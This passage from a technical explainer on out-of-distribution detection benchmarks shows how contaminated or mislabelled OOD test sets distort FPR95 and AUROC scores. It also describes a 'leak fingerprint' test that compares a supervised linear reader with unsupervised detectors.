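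Suppose half the images in an OOD test set are really ID. A perfect detector treats them like any other ID images, so it accepts 95% of them and none of the true outliers, which gives a measured FPR95 of 47.5%. Its AUROC is 0.75, since it ranks true outliers perfectly and the mislabelled images at chance. A detector that flags everything still has an FPR95 of zero. This contamination therefore makes good detectors score worse and increases the apparent benefit of drifting towards "OOD".

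Overlapping classes can also cause an adaptive detector to learn the wrong distinction. If the cars in the OOD set mostly appear in wide street scenes, and those in the ID set mostly fill the frame, the detector may learn to reject cars in street scenes. Its FPR95 then improves, and re-running the ID images shows no loss because few of them show cars in such scenes.

Researchers can check for ID objects directly by inspecting the OOD images, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did by hand to build NINCO, a test set without them. On NINCO, DCAC lowered MCM's FPR95 from 79.50% to 75.34%, much less than its average reduction of 18 points on four older OOD datasets. The smaller gain may not be due to contamination in the older datasets, since NINCO is in the near-OOD group, which is harder for most detectors. A cleaner test would remove the mislabelled images from the older datasets and compare DCAC's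 gain before and after.

### A trained class labelled as OOD

A benchmark can also label an entire ID class as OOD. Balachandran found such a case by accident while testing a detector on scanned documents, and described it in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (July 2026). The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, so it usually ranked the supposed outliers as more ID than the ID documents. Two standard distance-based detectors reached only 0.555 and 0.634.

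The supposed outliers were memos, a class that the network had learned to recognise and that the detectors' reference data also included. The detectors were right to accept new memos, but the benchmark counted this as an error.

Balachandran also trained a linear classifier on the features, using the true ID and OOD labels. This "supervised reader" shows whether the features contain enough information to separate the two groups, but it cannot serve as a detector because it needs labelled outliers. For the memos, its AUROC was 1.000 with all five random seeds.

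A made-up example shows why the two results together are informative. Suppose a network places invoices near the point (10, 0), letters near (0, 10) and memos near (0, 0). A supervised linear classifier can separate the memos from the rest. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest reference document can't if the reference data includes memos, because a new memo is as close to other memos as a new invoice is to other invoices. Its AUROC is about 0.5, or lower if memos are more alike than the other documents are. Removing the memos from the reference data leaves a new memo about 10 away from the nearest reference document, and AUROC rises to nearly 1.

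When a new class is merely hard to detect, the supervised reader usually makes mistakes too, because the network never learned to separate that class and it tends to overlap with known classes. For example, when newsgroup messages about Mac hardware were held out of training, unsupervised detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, and the supervised reader reached only 0.882.

Balachandran turned this contrast into a test he calls a leak fingerprint. It flags a benchmark as suspect if the reader's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best unsupervised detector's is below 0.65. He tried it on 52 settings built from four image networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean settings. It missed the cat leaks on both CIFAR-10 networks because the detectors scored cats as unusual even with cats in the reference data. The 52 settings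 share four networks, so they are weaker evidence than 52 independent cases would be.

Removing the suspect class from the reference data and scoring that class again is more reliable than using the fixed cutoffs. In all 20 such comparisons, the best unsupervised AUROC rose to at least 0.81, and the fingerprint disappeared. This requires no retraining, but the network has still learned the class. To get a fair benchmark result, Balachandran retrained the document network without memos. The original detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911, and the reader's fell slightly, to 0.985.

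With an adaptive detector, ID reevaluation could make this leak look like an improvement. If the detector stores memos as outliers and learns to flag them, its FPR95 improves, and the re-run shows no loss because the tester has left memos out of the ID set. In use, however, the detector would reject every memo. Adaptation could also raise the low AUROC that reveals the leak, so the tester should check for a low AUROC with a frozen detector first.

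Balachandran then checked 24 combinations of network and OOD dataset that are common in the literature. The fingerprint appeared in only one, a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. He attributes this to a difficult pairing rather than a leak, because CIFAR-10's broad classes resemble many of CIFAR-100's narrower ones. Standard image benchmarks seldom leave an OOD class in the reference data because they take their outliers from a separate dataset.

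However, the fingerprint does not always appear when there is a leak or when classes overlap. When Balachandran applied it to the document network's ordinary features, the kind he recommends for such audits, it appeared for the original memo leak with only two of five seeds. It also did not appear for CIFAR-10 networks with STL-10 as the outliers, although STL-10 shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Balachandran considers this correct because the reference data contained no STL-10 images, but most of those "outliers" are in-distribution by OpenOOD's class-based convention. The best unsupervised AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.80, probably because the detectors responded to differences between the two collections, so finding overlapping classes still requires comparing the class lists and looking at the images.
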